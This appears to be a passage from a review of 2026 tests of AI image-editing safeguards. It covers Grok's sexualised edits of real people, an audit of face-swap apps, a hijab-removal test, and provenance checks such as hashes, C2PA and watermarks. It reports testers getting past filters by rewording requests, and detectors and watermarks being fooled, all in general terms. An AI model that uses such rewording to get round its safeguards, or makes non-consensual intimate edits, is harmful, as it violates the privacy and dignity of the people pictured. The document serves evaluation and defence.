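| Public replies on X | Paying subscribers only | No edits of real people into revealing clothing | Far fewer pictures of people in minimal attire |
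| X's website and app | None | Blocks in places where such pictures are illegal | The Verge still obtained such edits in Britain |
| Grok's separate website and app | None | None mentioned | AI Forensics obtained photorealistic nudity |

X said it had blocked such pictures in some places, including Britain. The Verge's staff got around the block with free accounts, often just by rephrasing a request. Matthews (2026) points out that X did not mention Grok's separate website in its second announcement. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics could still upload a picture there and get a sexualised edit. AI Forensics reported that the website and app could also produce depictions of sexual acts.

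On 15 January, testers could have correctly reported a great improvement in Grok's public replies and no improvement on its website. Testers therefore need to identify the interface, country, account type and date when they report a result for "Grok" or "ChatGPT".

Yang and colleagues sent their benchmark requests through a developer interface, which skips ChatGPT's chat model. Requests that journalists type into the ordinary app go through that model first. The journalists' results are therefore more relevant to the public, while the benchmark results are more relevant to a company that builds its own product on the image model.

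### Grok later in 2026

Several later reports suggest that the filters against undressing real people improved. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a June WIRED investigation. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January appeared to have reduced such edits, and fewer of the pictures were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and of deepfake forums were also complaining about tighter moderation. Their complaints are indirect but fairly convincing evidence, since people have little reason to complain about a filter that doesn't stop them.

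The abuse continued, and in April NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire* reported that NBC News had found dozens of sexualised pictures of real people that users had shared on X in about a month. WIRED examined hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos made without the subjects' consent, mostly of famous women. Neither figure is a rate, and the website hid the dates of its pictures, so some of WIRED's examples could have predated the newer filters. Some may also not have involved an upload, because a model may have learned a celebrity's face in training.

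xAI told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that it had made technical changes to stop people from altering the clothing in photographs. The Commissioner concluded that xAI had not demonstrated that its safeguards worked. This is compatible with the researchers' view that they had helped, because the Commissioner was judging the evidence the company supplied. Repeating Reuters' requests on the same interface would give a more direct answer than either.

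xAI has also chosen a rule that is difficult to enforce. Elon Musk has said that Grok is meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, while X prohibits using its tools to undress real people. A company that bans all nudity can rely heavily on a nudity detector. xAI must also determine whether the person in the picture exists. An uploaded photograph is a useful clue, so the stricter rule could apply whenever someone supplies one, at the cost of refusing some edits to pictures of invented people.

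### Face-swap apps

People can make intimate pictures with obscure phone apps as well as with Grok, which receives a great deal of attention. A face-swap app puts the face from one photograph onto the body in another, usually as a joke among friends. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, May 2026) reports an audit of these apps.

They searched for "face swap" in Apple's and Google's app stores and collected 210 apps from each. They excluded 265, mostly because an app had no face-swap feature, accepted only the developer's own body pictures, had disappeared from the store or didn't work. The remaining 155 let users supply both the face and the body.

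The researchers gave each app four pairs of pictures, each with a clothed person's face and a nude body. The pairs showed a light-skinned woman, a light-skinned man, a dark-skinned woman and a dark-skinned man. All the people were AI-made so that no real person would appear in the results. When an app returned a vague error, the researchers tried again with only clothed pictures to avoid mistaking a crash for a safeguard. If that worked, they concluded that the app had blocked the nudity. If it didn't, they excluded the app as broken.

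| Result | iPhone apps | Android apps | All apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked all four pairs | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |
| Blocked some pairs | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked none | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |

46 of the 155 apps had some kind of safeguard, and 30 had one that worked every time. Several others displayed a warning against explicit material and then performed the swap.

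A difference this large between the stores would occur by chance about once in 80 comparisons. Daffalla and colleagues suggest it may arise because Google requires apps with generative AI to prevent prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of that kind. The stores also attract different developers, so the policy may not explain the whole difference, but Apple could plausibly copy it at little cost.

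Among the apps whose safeguards worked only some of the time, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin and three only on pictures of people with light skin. This fits earlier research on bias in such detectors, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 23 per cent of the time if each app were equally likely to fail on either skin tone. The audit also used just one pair for each combination of sex and skin tone, so something else in a picture, such as the lighting, could have caused a filter to fail.

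The count of 30 safe apps may be too high. A filter that misses one nude picture in five would still block all four pairs about 41 per cent of the time, if its misses are unrelated. The researchers also didn't try to evade the filters. An app might treat AI-made pictures differently from real photographs, which could make the count either too high or too low.

Nothing in an app's store listing helped predict the outcome. No app advertised that it could undress people. Popular apps were not significantly safer than others, and the most popular one, with more than 100 million installs on Android, failed on one of the four pairs. A third of the apps that blocked nothing prohibited explicit content in their terms of service, about the same share as among the safe apps. Daffalla and colleagues therefore recommend that Apple and Google test a sample of apps themselves, which seems to be the only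 way a store could find the unsafe ones.

These failures would be comparatively easy to fix. One of the two uploads was openly sexual, so an ordinary check of input images could have caught it without interpreting the edit. At least 81 of the apps process faces on a server, where a developer can add such a check for all users at once. The audit was done before the EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect in December, and some developers may have added filters since.

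### Head coverings and other harms outside the rules

In the autumn, the Guardian ran a small test for a different harm. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports that the newspaper gave four assistants an AI-made picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused at first, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without consent, but complied after the newspaper reworded the request. Anthropic's Claude replied that it had no image-editing feature and would not make the edit in any case.

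ChatGPT and Grok declined to remove a dress from an AI-made picture of a woman, although Grok offered a milder sexualised edit instead. ChatGPT did remove a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini removed both too, but refused to remove the turban at first.

The refusals over the dress suggest that the safeguards against nudity were working. The harm in removing a hijab comes from the change to the original picture, and no nudity rule covers it because the edit exposes only hair. A woman who wears a hijab may see a picture of herself without it as a serious violation of her privacy or religion, and others can use it to humiliate her. The Guardian ran its test after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a picture of a real Muslim woman whose hijab and long-sleeved dress someone had removed with unknown software. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized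 Hate, a US think tank, told the newspaper that such edits may not clearly break platform rules but still do harm.

The assistants' explanations give this reading some support. Grok described removing the hijab as a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change", and ChatGPT distinguished between uncovering a head and exposing a body. But a language model can produce a plausible reason without access to the filter that made the decision, so the assistants' actions are better evidence than their explanations.

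Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) cautions that the portraits were AI-made, so the results don't prove that every chatbot would alter a real woman's photograph. A system might recognise a synthetic portrait and relax its rules. Gemini's first answer suggests otherwise, since it raised the question of consent even though the portrait didn't show a real woman.

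A company could add a rule against removing religious clothing. Its filter would have to distinguish a hijab from a winter scarf, and the rule would also stop a woman from trying out a hairstyle on her own photograph. Asking about consent would help honest users, but anyone can lie. A company might reasonably accept refusing some harmless requests, though it would first have to decide that its policy should cover this harm.

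Safety filters can miss changes to a person's skin as well as to religious dress. Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026) describes a woman who found that an AI-edited workplace photograph had smoothed away the visible signs of her rare skin condition. BBC Wales then found that several AI tools removed visible differences from pictures. A filter for nudity or gore would miss this, but software could detect it by comparing the face before and after the edit.

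### No single ranking of products

Comparisons between products are fairest when testers send each product the same requests at about the same time, as three of the 2026 tests roughly did.

| Test | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta's assistant or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, January: sexualised edits without consent | 74 of 98 produced | Declined all | Declined all | Declined all |
| WIRED, June: sexualised scenes with celebrities | Source of the original material | Blocked | Mixed | Blocked |
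| Guardian, autumn: removing a dress | Declined | Declined | Not reported | Not tested |
| Guardian, autumn: removing a hijab | Produced | Produced | Produced after rewording | Not tested |

Grok was clearly the weakest in January, but in the Guardian's test ChatGPT did no better than Grok on the hijab, while Gemini at least hesitated. ChatGPT's record on sexual pictures was therefore a poor guide to how it treats religious dress. Claude also blocked WIRED's requests, but it has no image editor, so its refusals are evidence about a chat model's judgement and not about image filters.

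Like the benchmarks, these small tests are better at finding failures than at proving that a safeguard works. The companies could make outside tests more informative by announcing changes to their filters. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' questions about any changes between its two rounds of testing.

### What testers can lawfully ask for

The law also limits what outsiders can learn. Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could fall under the Take It Down Act, a US law against sharing intimate pictures, including AI-made ones, without consent. Its results therefore don't show how Grok would have handled the most explicit requests. Daffalla and colleagues worry that legal uncertainty could also deter app stores from testing with AI-made nude pictures. They want lawmakers to create a safe harbour, a legal exemption for people who test in good faith.

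Testing whether a product will make sexual imagery of children is much harder, because making or possessing such imagery is a serious crime in many countries. A tester whose request succeeded could be committing an offence. Daffalla and colleagues cite a proposal for a safe harbour that would cover researchers who assess whether image models can produce this material. Without one, researchers have good reason not to run such tests, even to protect children.

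Reuters, the Guardian, and Daffalla and colleagues used pictures of adults. AI Forensics looked for material that other people had already made. As of 19 January it was still finding pictures and videos from Grok's image generator that appeared to show minors, and it reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation with official status for flagging illegal content. Searching for existing material can prove that a safeguard has failed, but it can't measure how often the safeguard works.

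Outsiders can test some protections for children without asking for anything sexual. If a company forbids all edits to realistic photographs of children, as OpenAI did in March 2025, a parent can upload a photograph of their own child and ask the product to brighten it. If it does, the ban has failed, and the test has produced only a harmless image.

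## Provenance checks on uploaded and generated pictures

A provenance check uses evidence about where a picture came from, such as a match with a known picture, a signed record or a hidden watermark. Checking a picture when someone uploads it can stop an edit before it starts, while a mark on the finished picture can only help people trace it.

### Matching uploads against known pictures

The simplest upload check compares the picture with a list of known ones, such as confirmed child abuse images. Software computes a short code, called a fingerprint or hash, from each picture. With an exact hash, changing one pixel produces a different code. With a perceptual hash, a picture can still match after small changes, because the software first reduces it to a coarse version and then records its pattern as a string of bits. Two pictures match if their strings differ in at most a set number of places.

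*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) measured how well fingerprints identify altered copies of pictures. At a strict setting, a widely used perceptual hash called PDQ matched 49.5 per cent of the copies to their originals, and a general-purpose recognition network matched 65.0 per cent. Both averages depend on the mix of alterations in the test. Every method matched almost all copies that had been compressed, resized or changed in brightness or colour, while PDQ and similar hashes failed mainly when the geometry changed. PDQ should therefore find most copies that people repost without deliberately editing them.

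The strict setting allowed one false match in 10 million pairs of pictures, which may not be strict enough. A service compares each upload with its whole list, so

expected false matches per upload = r · D

where r is the chance that two unrelated pictures match and D is the number of pictures on the list. StopNCII, a service for victims of intimate image abuse, protects 2 million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. With a list that long, the benchmark's setting would produce 0.2 false matches per upload, or one for every five. Getting down to one per million uploads would take an r of 1 in 2 trillion. Large services therefore need much stricter settings, at the cost of missing more altered copies. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) reports that they do set near-matching for very high precision,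 to limit human review and protect users' privacy.

The same paper described perceptual hashes as widely vulnerable to deliberate attack, but reported no known real attack in more than a decade of use. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PDQ and two other common hashes fairly robust when attackers had a limited number of attempts and could not distort the picture much. Those limits are closer to what someone attacking an online service would face.

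StopNCII also protects the victim's privacy. According to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*, the victim selects a picture on their own device, and only its fingerprint leaves the device. Google planned to use these fingerprints to keep such pictures out of search results. An editing system could also check uploads against them, which would stop people from altering an intimate picture that its subject had already reported. This check would do little against the abuse seen on Grok, where people typically started from ordinary photographs that nobody had reason to report.

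### Signed records and how often they survive

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. After making a picture, a generator's software writes a record of how it was made, computes an exact hash of the picture data and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the record or the hashed part of the file has changed.

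*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the standard is meant only to reveal these two kinds of tampering, not to determine whether a picture is authentic. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, also warns that a valid record doesn't prove the content is true. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

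Most pictures online have no such record. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, the news industry's standards body found a record in only 15 of the 6,845 images it had collected by July 2026, or 0.22 per cent. Many cameras and programs never add a record, and *C2PA Investigations* (2025) notes that social media and professional publishing software routinely strip it. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) checked 200 pictures from X that OpenAI's generator had made. None still had its C2PA record, because X removes metadata on upload.

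Audits of AI labels provide broader but less direct evidence. A journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in early 2026 for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Indicator had found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts in a larger audit in October 2025. Every platform except Instagram had improved by the 2026 audit.

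A missing label doesn't prove that the mark was lost, because the generator may never have added one, or the platform may have kept the mark without reading it. Meta apparently didn't add C2PA records to pictures from its own AI site, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that three platforms failed to recognise pictures that Meta had marked with a different kind of metadata.

California's AI Transparency Act may help more pictures keep their provenance data. According to Young and colleagues, it will require large platforms from January 2027 to keep standard provenance data where feasible and show it to users. They worry that platforms may also display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

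### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can remain after the metadata is lost. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's watermark works. One neural network slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, so a company can use it with any generator, and another network learns to detect the change. The watermark can also hold a short message that helps to identify the source. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than 10 billion images and video frames.

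Gowal and colleagues tested the version of their watermark that they offer to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday processing. They set the detector to raise false alarms on 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. It found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks when the processing strength varied at random and 99.72 per cent when the processing was most severe. The best rival watermark scored 90.62 and 83.37 per cent.

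Google developed both the watermark and the test, so even a small outside check is valuable. Ali submitted 200 real photographs and the 200 AI-made pictures from X to OpenAI's detector. It flagged none of the real ones, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.8 per cent. It found SynthID in 36 of the AI-made pictures, all posted on or after 25 April 2026, when OpenAI seems to have started adding it. Those 36 were 65 per cent of the 55 AI-made pictures posted from that date on. The other 19 may never have had the watermark, because OpenAI was still introducing it or because people posted older pictures. The true survival rate on X is therefore probably higher than that, but the data don't show by how much.

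When few uploads carry a watermark, even a low false-alarm rate can make many of the flags wrong. Suppose a service checks a million uploads, of which 1,000 carry the watermark. At Google's test rates, the detector would correctly flag 997 and wrongly flag 999, so about half of its flags would be mistaken. A service that refuses flagged uploads would need a stricter setting.

Everyday processing is also an easier test for a watermark than a deliberate attempt to remove it. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers will still be able to remove the best watermarks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats surviving compression and surviving a later change to the picture's content as separate properties, and Google's figures establish only the first. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

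A missing watermark proves little about where an image came from. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public checking tool gives no firm result when it finds neither a C2PA record nor a SynthID watermark.

### What a mark can do for the people affected

Marks on finished pictures are most useful against deception. An accounts clerk who doubts a receipt can upload it to OpenAI's tool, and a positive result is a good reason to ask for the original. A C2PA record could help further because it can include which part of the picture was edited. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show this, along with small copies of the source pictures where possible. The clerk could then compare the receipt before and after the edit.

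A mark does much less for someone whose picture has been sexualised, because the picture is humiliating even if nobody believes it is real. Grok posted its edits from its own public account, so people on X already knew that AI had made them, and a label would have done little for the women pictured. A watermark might still help an investigator find the company responsible.

A picture's signed record and its watermark can also disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines pictures whose signed record describes human editing while the pixels contain an AI watermark. A person who checked only the record could be misled, so checking tools should compare the two. Young and colleagues favour linking them through a watermark that holds a reference number for retrieving a lost C2PA record.

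### When a generator's own picture comes back

A company can also check uploads for its own marks. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes an API that checks whether a file contains a C2PA record or a SynthID watermark. If it finds a valid C2PA record, it can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation. An editing system could run this check whenever a user uploads a picture.

Provenance checks could help when someone spreads a request over several small edits. If the system recognised a picture as its own and could find the earlier requests, it could check the whole series of changes and not just the latest one. The company would have to keep records that link pictures to requests, which would reduce users' privacy.

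The system should not relax its rules because a picture carries a watermark. OpenAI says its tool detects content "processed by" its products, which includes photographs that people have edited. If a man brightens a photograph of his colleague in ChatGPT, the result may contain the same watermark as a generated portrait of an invented woman. A rule that treated every watermarked face as fictional would remove the colleague's protection.

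Yang and colleagues compared how editing systems treat human-made and AI-made pictures, using 330 of each. For Google's system, OpenAI's system and the downloadable Qwen editor, the share of requests that went through differed by less than 2 percentage points between the two kinds. Alibaba's online Qwen service let through slightly fewer requests on AI-made pictures.

The downloadable editor allowed every request, so its result can't show whether a picture's origin mattered. Google's and OpenAI's systems each received 2,970 requests for each half, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 2.5 points between the halves, or more because each picture appeared nine times. The test therefore gives no sign that either system used a picture's origin to decide whether to allow a request.

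That doesn't mean the systems ignored provenance marks, because Yang and colleagues re-saved every picture as a PNG before sending it and did not test marks. The pictures came from a 2024 collection, so the AI-generated ones predated OpenAI's use of SynthID. A proper test of a provenance check would send the same picture twice, once with a valid mark and once without.

Despite this result, a picture's origin may matter for some edits. An edit that sexualises someone harms a real person if the photograph is real, and the benchmark's general-purpose instructions weren't designed to test that case. A violent picture, by contrast, may be equally disturbing whether a camera or a generator produced it, so treating the two alike is reasonable.

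### Permission from owners and from the people shown

An owner might want to mark a photograph "do not edit". The closest existing measure seems to be a set of consent controls for AI training, covered in World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. Refusing to let a company train on a picture is different from refusing to let its users edit it, so an editing system would need a separate, agreed signal. Platforms that strip metadata would remove any signal stored there. The signal would also reflect the wishes of whoever added it, often the photographer, and not necessarily those of the people in the photograph.

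In one possible design for a likeness check, people who agree to appear in edits register their faces, and software compares each uploaded face with theirs. OpenAI's cameo feature for Sora also relied on consent given in advance. The system card for Images 2.5 lists convincing deepfakes of real people as a risk but describes no check on likeness or consent.

The formula for false matches applies to faces too. Suppose two different people have a 1 in a million chance of matching. Comparing an upload only with the face of the user who sent it would rarely produce a false match, but comparing it with 5 million registered faces would produce five on average. With abuse imagery, a false match blocks an innocent user, but here it would let a stranger edit a picture of someone who never agreed. The system should therefore compare the upload with one named person rather than search the whole register.

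A correct likeness match doesn't establish which edits the person agreed to. A woman who lets friends put her in a holiday card has not agreed to appear in underwear. The system has to record which edits she allows and work out which one the user wants, so a likeness check can't replace conditioning-aware moderation. Editing a group photograph requires permission from everyone whose appearance would change.

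### Changes that owners add to their photographs

Some researchers have tried to protect photographs without relying on the company. Before posting a picture, the owner runs a program that makes small changes to the pixels. The changes are meant to disrupt the image editing model's encoder, which turns the upload into numbers, so that later edits fail.

Editors usually shrink large photographs first, which removes much of the protection. If the owner's change is spread evenly over fine and coarse detail, shrinking each side by a factor s leaves about 1/s² of its energy. At a factor of 4, that is one sixteenth. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, designed a method for owners who don't know how much an editor will shrink their photograph. It looks for the change δ that gives

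the largest possible value of min D(s, δ)

where D measures how much the change disturbs the encoder's numbers, and min takes the lowest value over the likely shrinking factors. In other words, the program keeps strengthening the protection at the size where it is weakest.

The researchers used four open models to edit protected copies of 160 large photographs and compared each result with the same edit of the unprotected photograph. A score of 0 would mean the protection made no difference. The table gives the score at the least favourable size.

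| Editor | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.192 | 0.463 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.184 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.166 | 0.386 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.183 | 0.269 |

This is a large improvement, but ordinary compression removes most of it. In a test on 40 of the photographs, compression reduced the new method's score from 0.398 to 0.150, below the 0.166 that the best earlier method scored on the same photographs without compression. Since many websites compress uploads, a protected photograph may lose much of its protection before anyone tries to edit it.

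The score also measures how different the edit is, not whether it is harmless, and a distorted picture could still humiliate a person who remains recognisable. Protecting one photograph took about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card, which few people own.

Protection against one model may not work against another. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) identifies this as a persistent problem, though *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, lists several newer methods with some reported success on models with a different design. *MIRAGE* (2026) found the existing protections it tested ineffective against commercial editing systems, which most people use. Guo and colleagues tested only open models and developed their protection with access to the same public encoders.

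*MIRAGE* proposes altering a photograph so that a system's own moderation rejects it. The attack in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* is similar, using altered pictures to make a guard refuse harmless requests, but here the owner wants the refusal. The protection could also stop the owner's friends from brightening the photograph, and a company could accidentally remove it by making its filter more robust against such alterations.

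The owner of a photograph has to choose the protection before posting it and can't update copies that other people have saved, while someone with a copy can wait for a new editing model that the protection doesn't stop. "Immunising" a photograph may make casual misuse more difficult for a while, but it doesn't make a sensitive photograph safe to post.

### Whether origin can settle permission

A system that let people edit only pictures with a C2PA record of their origin would have refused 6,830 of the 6,845 images in IPTC's sample, most of them presumably harmless. It would also have approved harmful edits to pictures with a valid record, because the record doesn't show what the next user intends.

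| Upload | A harmless edit | A harmful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed photograph of a colleague | Brightening it for her at her request | Sexualising her without consent |
| Unmarked scan of an old family photograph | Repairing a crease | Adding a relative to a meeting he never attended, to smear him |
| AI-made portrait of an invented man | Changing the background | Putting him on a forged identity card |

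In the first row, good provenance even makes the harmful edit worse, because it helps show that the victim is real. The opposite rule, relaxing the filters for AI-made pictures, fails in the third row.

A confirmed match with known child abuse material is enough to refuse an upload, because no edit would make the picture acceptable. For most other pictures, provenance is better treated as evidence to consider together with the requested edit. A request to remove a photo agency's watermark is less suspicious if the agency's signed record names the photographer and the system has verified that the user is that photographer, although the agency may still own the rights. If a shop's till has signed a receipt, the system has a strong reason to refuse to change the total. A plumber's unsent quote would have no such signature, so he could still correct it.
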